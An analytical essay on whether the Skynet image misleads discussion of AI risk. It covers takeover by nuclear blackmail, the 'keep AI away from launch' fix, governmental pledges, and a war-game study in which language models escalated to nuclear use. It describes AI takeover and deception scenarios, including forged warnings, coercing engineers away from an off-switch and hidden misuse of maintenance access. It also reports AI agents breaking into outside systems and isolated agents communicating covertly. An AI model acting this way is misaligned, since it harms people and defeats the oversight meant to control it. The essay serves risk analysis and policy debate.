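According to the answer in the thread, control does make killing everyone easier. An AI in control can order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build a weapon under a false pretext. It also doesn't need to hurry, because humanity would probably never regain control after losing it.

The commenter is right that the Observatory has not found a way for missiles to kill everyone. But RAND's hypothesis covered any scenario a person could describe, including one in which an AI first takes control and later exterminates its subjects, rather than attacking directly. The team tested a narrower claim than it had stated.

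The four capabilities support the Observatory's case more than it seems to have realized. An AI that already ruled would have access to chemical plants and laboratories, would have less need to hide, and could order its subjects to build the robots that would later replace them. The only one of RAND's requirements left would be the objective of causing extinction. The Observatory says that extinction could follow "if desired", but doesn't explain why an AI with obedient subjects would desire it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) puts the events in the same order and is more definite, describing a loss of control in which AI disempowers humanity and extinction is the likely result.

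Researchers often treat extinction and permanent disempowerment together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Because their estimates covered both outcomes, a proof that AI could never kill everyone would not show that these researchers were wrong.

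### Ruling by nuclear threat

Nuclear weapons look very different if the Observatory is right about what to measure. If the same share of the population died today as died in Rotterdam, the death toll would be about a million. At 82,000 deaths per weapon, thirteen warheads would kill that many people.

Rotterdam is a poor guide to whether thirteen would be enough, though. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops were already in the city, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht too. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy the country the next morning. Britain, which no army had reached, kept fighting through the air raids of 1940 and 1941, which killed more than 40,000 civilians in a population of nearly 48 million, six or seven times the Dutch share. An AI with missiles but no soldiers or robots would be closer to Germany's position against Britain.

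The Dutch also expected to live if they surrendered. A threat works only when people believe that obedience will save them, so an AI known to want everyone dead would have nothing to offer in return for surrender. RAND's first capability, the objective of causing extinction, would therefore make threats less effective unless the AI hid it. Colossus is in a much better position to threaten people than Skynet because it sincerely promises peace.

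The surrender wasn't permanent, either. The Dutch government went to London and stayed in the war, and the Allies freed the country in 1945. To disempower humanity, an AI ruling by threat would have to keep control for far longer than Germany did, and its victims could have no allies left to rescue them. If it held only one country's missiles, other nuclear states could attack its data centres as long as they were willing to risk retaliation.

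The AI would also have to keep the weapons working. Modern warheads generally contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and half of any supply decays in about twelve years, so technicians have to replace it regularly. An AI without capable robots would depend on its subjects to service the weapons it threatened them with. Colossus catches the engineers who tamper with its warheads, but a real AI would have to catch every attempt, or at least make people believe it would.

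These obstacles are serious, but they do not include the survival of a billion people after a nuclear war. The objection that nuclear war would not kill everyone counts against an AI like Skynet, but hardly at all against one like Colossus. A writer who fears only extinction can reasonably leave the missiles out or give them a secondary role, but one who also fears disempowerment needs a different reason to do so.

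An AI well short of superintelligence could attempt blackmail if it controlled some weapons and could watch the people who might take them back.

The difference also matters for policy. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because he thinks people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch more closely for pandemics and pay for research on AI safety. Cutting arsenals from 12,000 warheads to 1,000 would make a nuclear winter much milder, whoever started the war, but it would do much less to prevent blackmail with thirteen warheads.

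## The worry that the image suggests an easy fix

Vermeer recommends several precautions, but someone who knows the danger mainly from *The Terminator* might think of only one, keeping computers away from the launch controls. Few AI risk writers say they avoid the scenario because audiences might reason this way.

Examples of the inference itself are easier to find. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, made it after the US State Department commissioned a report on the security risks of weaponised AI. EFF names *WarGames* and *The Terminator* alongside newer worries, such as simulations in which AI chose nuclear weapons too readily. It observes that these scenarios all end in a launch or a near miss because a computer could fire the missiles or convinced people that an attack was coming. It then says that not giving computers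 the capability to launch devastating weapons is "one easy way to avoid a lot of this".

EFF says that nobody should let an algorithm take the final decision, and that governments should build safeguards so that generative AI can't fake a launch order. The safeguards are necessary because an AI that can't launch weapons could still deceive somebody who can, so even the easy fix takes more than disconnecting a computer. The two precautions together may or may not prevent a nuclear war, but EFF goes further and claims that people can avoid the "much-feared AI apocalypse" just by keeping a human finger on the button. EFF is therefore presenting a precaution against one catastrophe as an answer to AI catastrophe in general.

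EFF has its own theory of AI, so it would be unfair to blame the films for this. The theory comes partly from the linguist Emily Bender, who calls language models "stochastic parrots" because they echo patterns in what people have given them. On this theory, an AI has no aims of its own, and one trained on data in which countries nearly always retaliate would launch the first time it mistook a flock of birds for missiles. If AI can never do more than this, it's dangerous only where people connect it to something dangerous, and disconnecting it is the right response. Anyone who worries about misaligned AI disagrees with the theory, and would still disagree if the Skynet films had never been made.

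The psychologist Steven Pinker offers a similar solution in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He imagines a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, always on, tamperproof and in control of everything, and advises people not to build one. This would have been good advice for the President in *Colossus*, who knew what he was building, but it is less useful to a developer who builds a dangerous AI without meaning to.

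Pinker also thinks that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it could not build its own processors, power supply or robots. The easy fix depends on a premise like this, since withholding weapons isn't enough if an AI can become dangerous without being connected to them. In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios, the AI gets human cooperation by paying or deceiving people.

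James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, has less faith in the fix than EFF does. According to The A.V. Club, he told Rolling Stone in 2025 that he still sees a danger of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if people combine AI with weapons, including nuclear ones. He thinks people may be smart enough to keep a human in the loop, but adds that human mistakes have already brought the world close to nuclear war.

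### The argument on LessWrong

In March 2023 Lucas Pfeifer posted *Limit intelligent weapons* on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. He argued that the first step towards alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend, is to stop building intelligent machines designed to kill. His examples were drone swarms, robot dogs with guns and AI fighter pilots rather than nuclear missiles. He accepted that intelligent weapons can be more precise and can save soldiers' lives, but warned that a future AI that turned malicious could take them over and use them.

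Forum members disliked the post, which has minus 11 points in *Autonomous Weapons*, LessWrong's index of posts on the subject. Some objections were about tone. A moderator, for example, thought Pfeifer was trying to build a consensus before making his case. But the comments also include a clear argument against relying on the easy fix.

One commenter calls the focus on restricting weapons "security theater", a precaution that looks reassuring but doesn't deal with the threat. The commenter accepts that it might save lives, but doesn't think it would help to prevent extinction. The argument has four steps:

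1. If an AI uses weapons against its operators' wishes, they will try to stop it, and they will either succeed eventually or never succeed.
2. If they succeed, people are still alive, so this AI was probably not the kind that could cause extinction, even if it caused an enormous disaster.
3. If they never succeed, the AI is so capable that it could have acquired weapons for itself.
4. So giving an AI weapons never decides whether humanity survives, only how much harm a less dangerous AI does.

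Pfeifer agrees that an AI could threaten humanity without being given weapons, and that people will eventually need a complete solution to alignment. He wants to secure weapons first because they act quickly. They can destroy a city in a day, whereas an AI working through the economy or politics would need months or years. He thinks a secret operation is more likely to be discovered the bigger it is and the longer it takes, so an AI that has to start without weapons is easier to catch.

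Another participant replies that weapons are weak compared with social, economic and environmental change. Even if an AI fired every nuclear weapon, some people would survive. If it fired only a few, it would probably hurt itself, because humanity would take the warning, unite and unplug its hardware. The participant thinks an AI is more likely to cause extinction by competing with people for land and resources, as modern humans may have done with the Neanderthals. People have driven far more species extinct by taking their habitat than by hunting them.

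The disagreement is partly about how to use limited time and attention. The commenter who made the security theatre argument worries that work on weapons would take effort away from preventing extinction. Another, who had published a similar proposal, thinks Yudkowsky's followers care only about making the software safe and ignore other defences because they expect an AI that could kill people "with a butter knife and no hands". Pfeifer's side of the thread also answers people who think AI will become powerful too fast for limits on weapons to matter. They argue that the only remedy would then be a worldwide ban on AI research, and that governments could agree to limit weapons first because that idea has much more support.

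### An AI that is unstoppable only with weapons

The third step of the security theatre argument is its weakest because it assumes that whether people can stop an AI depends only on the AI itself. It also depends on what the AI controls.

Suppose that engineers could switch off a particular AI at any time. If their government gives it nuclear missiles and a way to monitor its own power supply, it can threaten to destroy a city whenever somebody goes near the switch. The engineers may now be unable to stop the AI, and only because their government armed it. The AI is no cleverer than before, and it could never have acquired the missiles by itself.

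For an AI like this, access to weapons can decide whether humanity keeps control of its future. The security theatre argument is about everyone dying, so it leaves out an AI that, like Colossus, rules people by threat. Karnofsky's human-level AIs could be in a similar position.

The argument works better for AIs at the extremes of capability. Some would be too weak to keep control of an arsenal for long, while a superintelligence might not need anyone to give it one. The weapons make the difference for AIs in between, and nobody knows how long AI development would stay in that range. Securing weapons would matter little if an AI passed through it in a week, but could matter a great deal if AIs stayed at roughly human level for years. *If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour of banning remote controlled weapons* considers AIs that are fast and very good at hacking, and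 recommends strict limits on both remote-controlled and autonomous weapons.

A defender of the argument could reply that an AI without weapons would eventually become strong enough to make its own, so withholding them only delays the danger. That may be true if people waste the delay, but they could use it to notice that the AI is misaligned and switch it off.

The second step also assumes that stopping the AI stops the harm. This is nearly right for existing nuclear weapons. Engineers who switched off an AI after a launch could not call the missiles back, but the evidence on nuclear winter suggests that many people would survive. Engineered diseases might be different, because if an AI released a combination that could kill everyone, people might switch it off the next morning and still die. In that case, even an AI that was easy to stop could cause extinction if somebody gave it access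 to the right laboratory.

The commenter is therefore right that withholding weapons would not make a superintelligence safe, but wrong that access to weapons can never determine whether humanity survives.

### Other pictures of dangerous AI

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, tried to replace the image with a joke. He wrote *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a short book on AI risk, at MIRI's request, and called its first chapter "Terminator versus the AI". In the opening, which the technology ethics think tank IEET reproduces, Skynet has time machines and an army of robots but is afraid of another AI that has no weapons. It sends a Terminator back in time to destroy this AI, a simple program on a laptop in a university IT department, where somebody has propped open the high-security entrance with a fire extinguisher. The Terminator machine-guns the whole place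 and prepares to fire a final bullet into the laptop.

Armstrong (2014) argues in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* that people should worry about extreme intelligence, which the Terminator lacks, though it is strong, armoured and very hard to destroy. He compares humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are not much smaller. Yet there are only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, while humans number in the billions and have industry.

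Armstrong's complaint is about robots and physical strength. He doesn't discuss the easy fix, though his story suggests an answer to it, because nobody could make the program on the laptop safe by taking away weapons it doesn't have. He also compares the program with Arnold Schwarzenegger's character rather than with Skynet, which *The Terminator* describes as "a new order of intelligence".

Yudkowsky had made a broader objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). When he brought up advanced AI, people often mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and some asked whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. To him this sounded like asking whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri. He thinks viewers treat the films as historical cases, although the events never happened. He doesn't think they believe the films are prophecies,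 since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack.

Yudkowsky also argues that a story is a bad place to start a forecast. A forecaster can say "I don't know", but a novelist or screenwriter has to choose one future and fill in the details. He measures the problem in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If a scenario as specific as *The Matrix* takes 100 bits to pick out, it is one of about 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities. The first 98 bits would narrow these to four, so nearly all the evidence is needed to justify considering the scenario at all, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

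The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, but the seized arsenal scenario has the same problem. One label covers separate claims about control, motive, effect and survival, and somebody who has seen the film may accept them all together. Yudkowsky's own story about molecular machines is also very specific, although he offered it only as an example of what an AI might do.

In his essay, he objects to using fiction as evidence and to the way the films frame the discussion as a war between people and robots, but he doesn't mention the easy fix. If he is right, a film can't show either that AI is dangerous or that disconnecting it from weapons would save anyone.

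*The Top Myths About Advanced AI* is by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies. The institute complains about news stories illustrated with evil-looking armed robots, which it thinks combine the mistakes of worrying about consciousness, evil and robots. A heat-seeking missile isn't conscious, but it has a goal in the sense that matters to the person it is chasing. People can flood an anthill by building a dam without hating ants. And a superintelligence would need only an internet connection to make money, manipulate leaders, pay people to help it or develop weapons nobody understands.

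The institute objects to the malice and the robots in the image. It doesn't mention the easy fix of not giving AI weapons, but an AI that can develop its own weapons would be dangerous even if nobody gave it any. The institute hasn't given up on the image completely, since its reading list recommends an e-book with a "Terminator" scenario "that's more plausible than the movie version".

The complaint about malice doesn't fit *The Terminator* very well. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Skynet acts to protect itself, not out of hatred. Many AI risk writers expect a misaligned AI to have the same motive, because people might stop it from achieving its goals. But the journalist Kelsey Piper rejected the comparison by describing robots with "a deep loathing for humanity". skluug suspects that people who make this complaint are thinking of *The Matrix*,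 in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) also describes Skynet as malevolent, but it gives a better reason to avoid the films. Critics of AI risk often attack film plots instead of the arguments, and some attribute those plots to authors who have tried to distance themselves from them.

### What the films do to public opinion

Most people have seen at least one of the films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, including *The Terminator*. In another survey it cites, 58 per cent got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure doesn't separate films from social media. The paper also reports Stephen Cave and colleagues' warning that inaccurate stories about AI could affect regulation.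 None of this shows what people conclude from the films.

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran the closest thing to a test. As they explain in Good Authority, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science fiction films and programmes they had seen. Half answered the science fiction questions first, which reminded them of killer robots before they gave their opinions on real weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed respondents' opinions.

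Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on people in general. Carpenter also found that people supported a campaign to ban the weapons just as much when it had "killer robots" in its name. She concludes that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever anyone calls them. The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction, who were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the science fiction questions first.

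This is some evidence against the idea that mentioning the films easily changes people's opinions. But most participants had probably known about killer robots for years, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder, not of growing up with *The Terminator*. The difference between heavy viewers and everyone else may also have causes other than the films. And someone can oppose autonomous weapons without thinking that a ban would make AI safe.

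*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction in general. The stories made participants more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. If stories about AI had the same effect, audiences might want drastic measures instead of an easy fix, but the experiments did not test that.

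The claim that the image makes people believe in an easy fix is plausible, but none of this research tests whether people who imagine an AI seizing nuclear missiles think that keeping AI away from such weapons would make it safe. Researchers could find out by giving one group a story about missiles and another a story about an engineered disease, and then asking both which precautions would make AI safe.

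Before President Joe Biden signed his 2023 order on AI, he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. His aide Bruce Reed, who watched it with him, told reporters that if Biden hadn't been worried already, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Fortune, 2023). Reed's remark doesn't show that the film influenced the order. But the order dealt with much more than weapons, so seeing an AI attack a submarine evidently didn't convince Biden that protecting submarines would be enough.

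### The case for keeping the image

skluug thinks AI risk writers should say that the danger is like *The Terminator*, apart from the time travel. Both the film and the writers suppose that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals. The film doesn't show what a real superintelligence could do, but skluug thinks this makes the real danger "worse than Terminator", not unlike it.

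skluug suspects that writers reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound silly. This can backfire if they tell people that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describe machines killing everyone. The audience may wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the writer is hiding something. It would be simpler to begin with a story people already know and explain what it gets wrong.

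Films have sometimes helped people take other dangers seriously. skluug quotes Ord's account of how asteroid defence won political support in the 1990s, after people saw a comet hit Jupiter and two films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, imagined a similar impact on Earth. Ord isn't optimistic about repeating that success with other risks.

Journalists still use the Skynet story, and not only when writing about nuclear weapons. Fortune (2026) retold it after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The comparison made sense even though the incident involved no missiles. This suggests that for some people Skynet stands for any AI that gets out of control, though one article can't show how readers understand the image.

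Avoiding the image can also mislead people. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a catastrophe in which AI systems seek influence and eventually take over. The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews covered it in an article meant to correct the popular picture, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier," but he left out the military. As skluug explains, Matthews took "influence" to mean the ability to persuade people. Christiano replied that he had also meant control of resources, with "controls the military" as a central example, and that this part of his scenario was more like *The Terminator*. In a comment on skluug's post that is evidently his, Matthews admits that he hadn't seen the film in a while and accepts the correction.

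More concrete alternatives would not avoid the easy-fix problem. If writers describe an AI that needs only an internet connection, readers may conclude that keeping AI offline is enough. If they describe an engineered disease, readers may think that stricter laboratory rules would solve the problem. Someone in the LessWrong thread does call for heavy regulation of laboratories, though not as a complete solution. Any vivid example draws attention to one method, so this worry gives writers little reason to replace missiles with a different weapon, and a better reason to explain that an AI might have other options.

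A misleading image can still show something that could happen. A film about a bomb on an airliner may give passengers the wrong idea about why most planes crash, but bombs have destroyed airliners. Similarly, *The Terminator* may leave people too confident that they can make AI safe by controlling its access to weapons, even if an AI could one day seize an arsenal. EFF's advice can be good for nuclear weapons without addressing every danger from AI.

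## What keeping humans in charge of launch does and does not prevent

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping endorsed a version of EFF's advice. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the statement.

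The one-sentence pledge doesn't define human control or give either government a way to check whether the other keeps it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a slightly broader promise to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, as well as in carrying it out. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement.

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Congress can change that law, and a president can drop a predecessor's statement, but AI Frontiers cited both as barriers in June 2026. Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, wrote a few months earlier that the United States and China reject leaving nuclear decisions to AI alone. His paper appears in the Federation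 of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists.

If governments keep their promise to leave humans in charge of launch, none of them will deliberately hand over its missiles to an AI, as the President does in *Colossus*. An AI could still cause a launch without anyone's permission, or with the agreement of the person in charge.

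### Why governments would keep the decision anyway

AI Frontiers argues that governments would keep the launch decision in human hands even without a promise to do so, mainly because of how politicians think. Using nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and people who reach high office seldom doubt their own judgement. They wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, much less start a nuclear war. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. AI Frontiers suspects that Biden and Xi agreed so easily to keep humans in charge because neither would ever have considered giving the decision to an AI.

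Armed forces also have little use for AI that controls nuclear launches. They want AI for conventional wars, in which they have to repeatedly find moving targets, strike them and check the results. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. A government might not advertise such a project, however, which weakens this evidence. An AI in charge of nuclear weapons would also be difficult to build, because it would have to resist enemies who fed it misleading data, which engineers have found very hard to achieve, and it would have no real nuclear wars to learn from.

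The Soviet Union complicates this argument. Long describes Perimetr, a semi-automated system for retaliating if the country's leaders were dead. Once someone activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch without further action by the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step to launch. But a leader who expects to die in an enemy's first strike gives up nothing by delegating the decision to retaliate. Long thinks a ruler who distrusts the generals and refuses to name a successor might want an AI that imitates the ruler's decisions.

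AI Frontiers is therefore more convincing about the decision to start a nuclear war than about retaliation. A system built for retaliation would still be dangerous, because a false alarm could trigger a launch.

### How AI could lead people to start a war

AI Frontiers also warns that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war themselves, and describes three ways this could happen.

Keeping humans in charge of launch does not prevent an arms race. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16 per cent as many. Leaders don't seem to believe that 16 per cent of a rival's AI would be enough. They fear that a country that falls behind in AI will never catch up, so they see every advance by the other side as a possible catastrophe. The specialists who met in February 2026 discussed a related danger, that AI might find missiles or submarines a country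 had thought were hidden. A government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them first.

Keeping humans in charge of launch also doesn't prevent miscalculation. Intelligence agencies can count an enemy's warheads, but they can't easily measure how capable its AI is, and nobody knows how well a high benchmark score predicts performance on a battlefield. In the 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. According to AI Frontiers, these errors contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Since states keep their military AI secret, opposing systems may meet for the first time in a real crisis.

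The last is machine speed. AI Frontiers mainly uses the term for weapons that leave people less time to think. Hypersonic gliders use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them late. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and respond, and AI Frontiers says these weapons cut that to less than ten. The gliders worsen an existing problem, since missiles from submarines near the coast could already arrive about that quickly. At the February meeting, a panellist pointed out that delay can give diplomats time to calm a crisis.

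In all three cases a human gives the order, so a war could begin without anyone breaking the Biden–Xi pledge. None of them involves a seized arsenal, because no AI acts against its makers' wishes. AI Frontiers concludes that governments should work on these dangers instead of "purely symbolic measures to keep AI from nuclear weapons". Calling the measures purely symbolic is a little unfair, because AI Frontiers lists the law and the pledge among its reasons for thinking that no AI will be put in charge of launch. These measures could also restrain a future leader who wants to put one in charge, even if they restrain nobody today.

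### People who decide on false information

A human in the loop can refuse to launch, but only if they have a reason to. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, asked 32 experts how AI and other new technologies might affect nuclear security. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports the range of their answers rather than a consensus. NTI's advisers had worried that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient", because new technologies can corrupt the information the human relies on. Several experts feared that a president might make "good decisions based on bad information".

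Most of these experts had hostile states in mind, not an AI acting alone. But a forged video would have the same effect on a president who believed it, whoever made it, which is why RAND's team counted deception as a route to a launch. Deception could also discourage a launch. An attacker might convince the president that a real attack was a false alarm, or that American forces were too unreliable to retaliate, and this could make an attack on the United States more tempting.

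An AI could mislead a president even if nobody meant it to. One expert worried that briefing papers a language model wrote in an instant would look as polished as work officials had spent days arguing over. A president who had never practised a nuclear decision might assume somebody had checked the model's papers.

Long describes how a president could gradually come to depend on such a system. American presidents already have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, the Black Book. Long imagines putting its pages on a tablet, then adding links to databases, then letting the software infer what the president is looking for, and finally letting it recommend what to do. He thinks each step could be reasonable but would probably add risk. AI Frontiers says leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. That may be true, but software that selects what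 a leader reads would already have helped form that judgement.

The American rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack offers some protection, as long as the two remain independent. If one AI combined the infrared and radar data before anyone saw them, a fault in that AI could defeat both checks. As a remedy, Shaw and colleagues discuss having several distinct models vote, but models that learned from similar data could still make the same mistake. The models would also have to learn partly from invented attacks, because nobody has ever observed a large nuclear attack.

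AI could also make warnings more reliable. The NTI experts often mentioned this, and Long thinks the risk of a false alarm from AI is modest compared with the risk from the existing system, which is already highly automated. They could be right about ordinary faults and sensor noise. But a system that makes fewer accidental errors may still be easier to fool deliberately, and a misaligned AI may itself deceive the people who rely on it.

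Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't determine who controls them afterwards. Long considers an AI that could redesign an attack while it was under way, for example by sending a second missile if the first failed. He puts this at the risky end of his scale even if a human has to authorise the changes. The Biden–Xi statement doesn't mention this, and its wording would allow a president to decide to use nuclear weapons and let an AI choose the targets.

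### The King's College war games

In February 2026 a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), made headlines by having three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more drastic, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

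At least one side used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The table shows how often each model went that far.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
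| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to full strategic war, so only Gemini chose full strategic war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

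GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent when it had a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another. This is a good reason to be cautious about AI advisers, because a president warned of a nuclear attack always has a deadline.

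The 95 per cent figure has caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it in the headline for threats and other signals, while Payne gives it both for games in which the two sides signalled and for games with tactical nuclear use. A game counted as having nuclear use if either side used a nuclear weapon once, and some games lasted 40 turns. AI Frontiers writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time, which could be read as nearly every decision.

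The results don't show what a state would do, partly because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more drastic action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the rules Payne describes include no penalty for civilian deaths. He also gave one of the leaders a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios told the models that their opportunity might not come again. A model that attacked under those instructions may just have been trying to win the game.

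Real leaders also have to deal with advisers, allies and the crews who carry out their orders, whereas a model's choice took effect immediately. No humans played the same game, so the study can't show whether people would have been more careful, though Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of GPT-5.2's change. Newer models have replaced all three.

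The study is even weaker evidence for the seized arsenal scenario. The models used weapons the game had given them, in roles Payne had written, and didn't take control of anything. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he says "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is concerned that armed forces already use these systems to advise human strategists and will do so more as the systems improve.

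### Whether anyone can guarantee that an AI is not connected

Whether a government can keep AI disconnected from nuclear weapons depends on what counts as "connected". It can refuse to give any AI the authority to launch and can inspect its own systems to make sure, but it can't easily inspect a rival's.

A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether would come too late. The specialists who met in February 2026 noted that parts of the system already use it. For example, Long says analysts use machine learning to help sort the satellite images behind American target lists. No government can promise that AI will never influence a launch decision, because the people who make it also read the news, answer the phone and talk to advisers who use AI.

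Many military computers have an air gap, meaning no link to outside networks. This makes them much harder for an outside AI to reach, but it doesn't protect them from an AI installed on the inside. The Federation of American Scientists expects many nuclear-related AI systems to run behind air gaps. It also warns that tools meant for support work could gradually take on more sensitive decisions, and recommends that agencies require new tests and approval before that happens.

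Long considers AI least risky in logistics and maintenance, including routine updates to software and cryptographic keys. This makes sense if the concern is accidental error, because people have time to find a maintenance mistake before it matters, but it makes less sense for a misaligned AI, which could deliberately misuse the same access and try to hide it. Someone worried about the seized arsenal scenario might prefer an AI that gives the president bad advice that others can see to one that maintains the launch software.

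In 2026, AI agents accessed outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI concluded in a technical report that its own agents were probably responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and files.

These events are weak evidence of whether an AI could reach a nuclear launch system. Hugging Face runs an internet service, so its computers have to accept connections from strangers. Launch systems don't have to, and they depend on specialised equipment and on procedures that people carry out. An AI that breaks into one internet company may have found an unusually weak target, and breaking in doesn't show that it could cross an air gap.

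The events show that an organisation can be wrong about having isolated an AI. Nuclear forces isolate their systems far more carefully than a company running an experiment does, but they have to maintain that isolation for decades while suppliers, software and staff change. The Federation notes that some proposals would bring commercial systems into the future American command network. An upgrade may compromise an air gap that was sound when engineers built it, so people have to keep checking it.

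### Writers who kept nuclear war in view

Some AI risk writers still discuss nuclear war, though usually one that people or automatic systems start by mistake. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside retell the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 who correctly judged that computer reports of incoming American missiles were a false alarm. They warn that an AI in his place might have started a nuclear war. They discuss this danger as part of competition between states, which they expect to push armed forces to automate, and treat rogue AIs separately.

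Their paper came out the year before the Biden–Xi statement. Petrov's case is the best example of what such a pledge can prevent, since a person who can doubt the computer is a safeguard against a faulty one. But Petrov was suspicious partly because the computer showed only a handful of missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real attack. An AI that forged a warning to cause a war would probably choose a more believable number.

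Two years later, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum called nuclear instability an underrepresented risk of AI. They oppose the view that a powerful country should race its rivals to build AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argue that such a race would make nuclear and other catastrophes more likely, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They propose international cooperation instead, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. A rule about who may order a launch can't replace such cooperation, because a leader who believes that a rival is about to gain permanent control may decide, without any help from a machine, to attack first.
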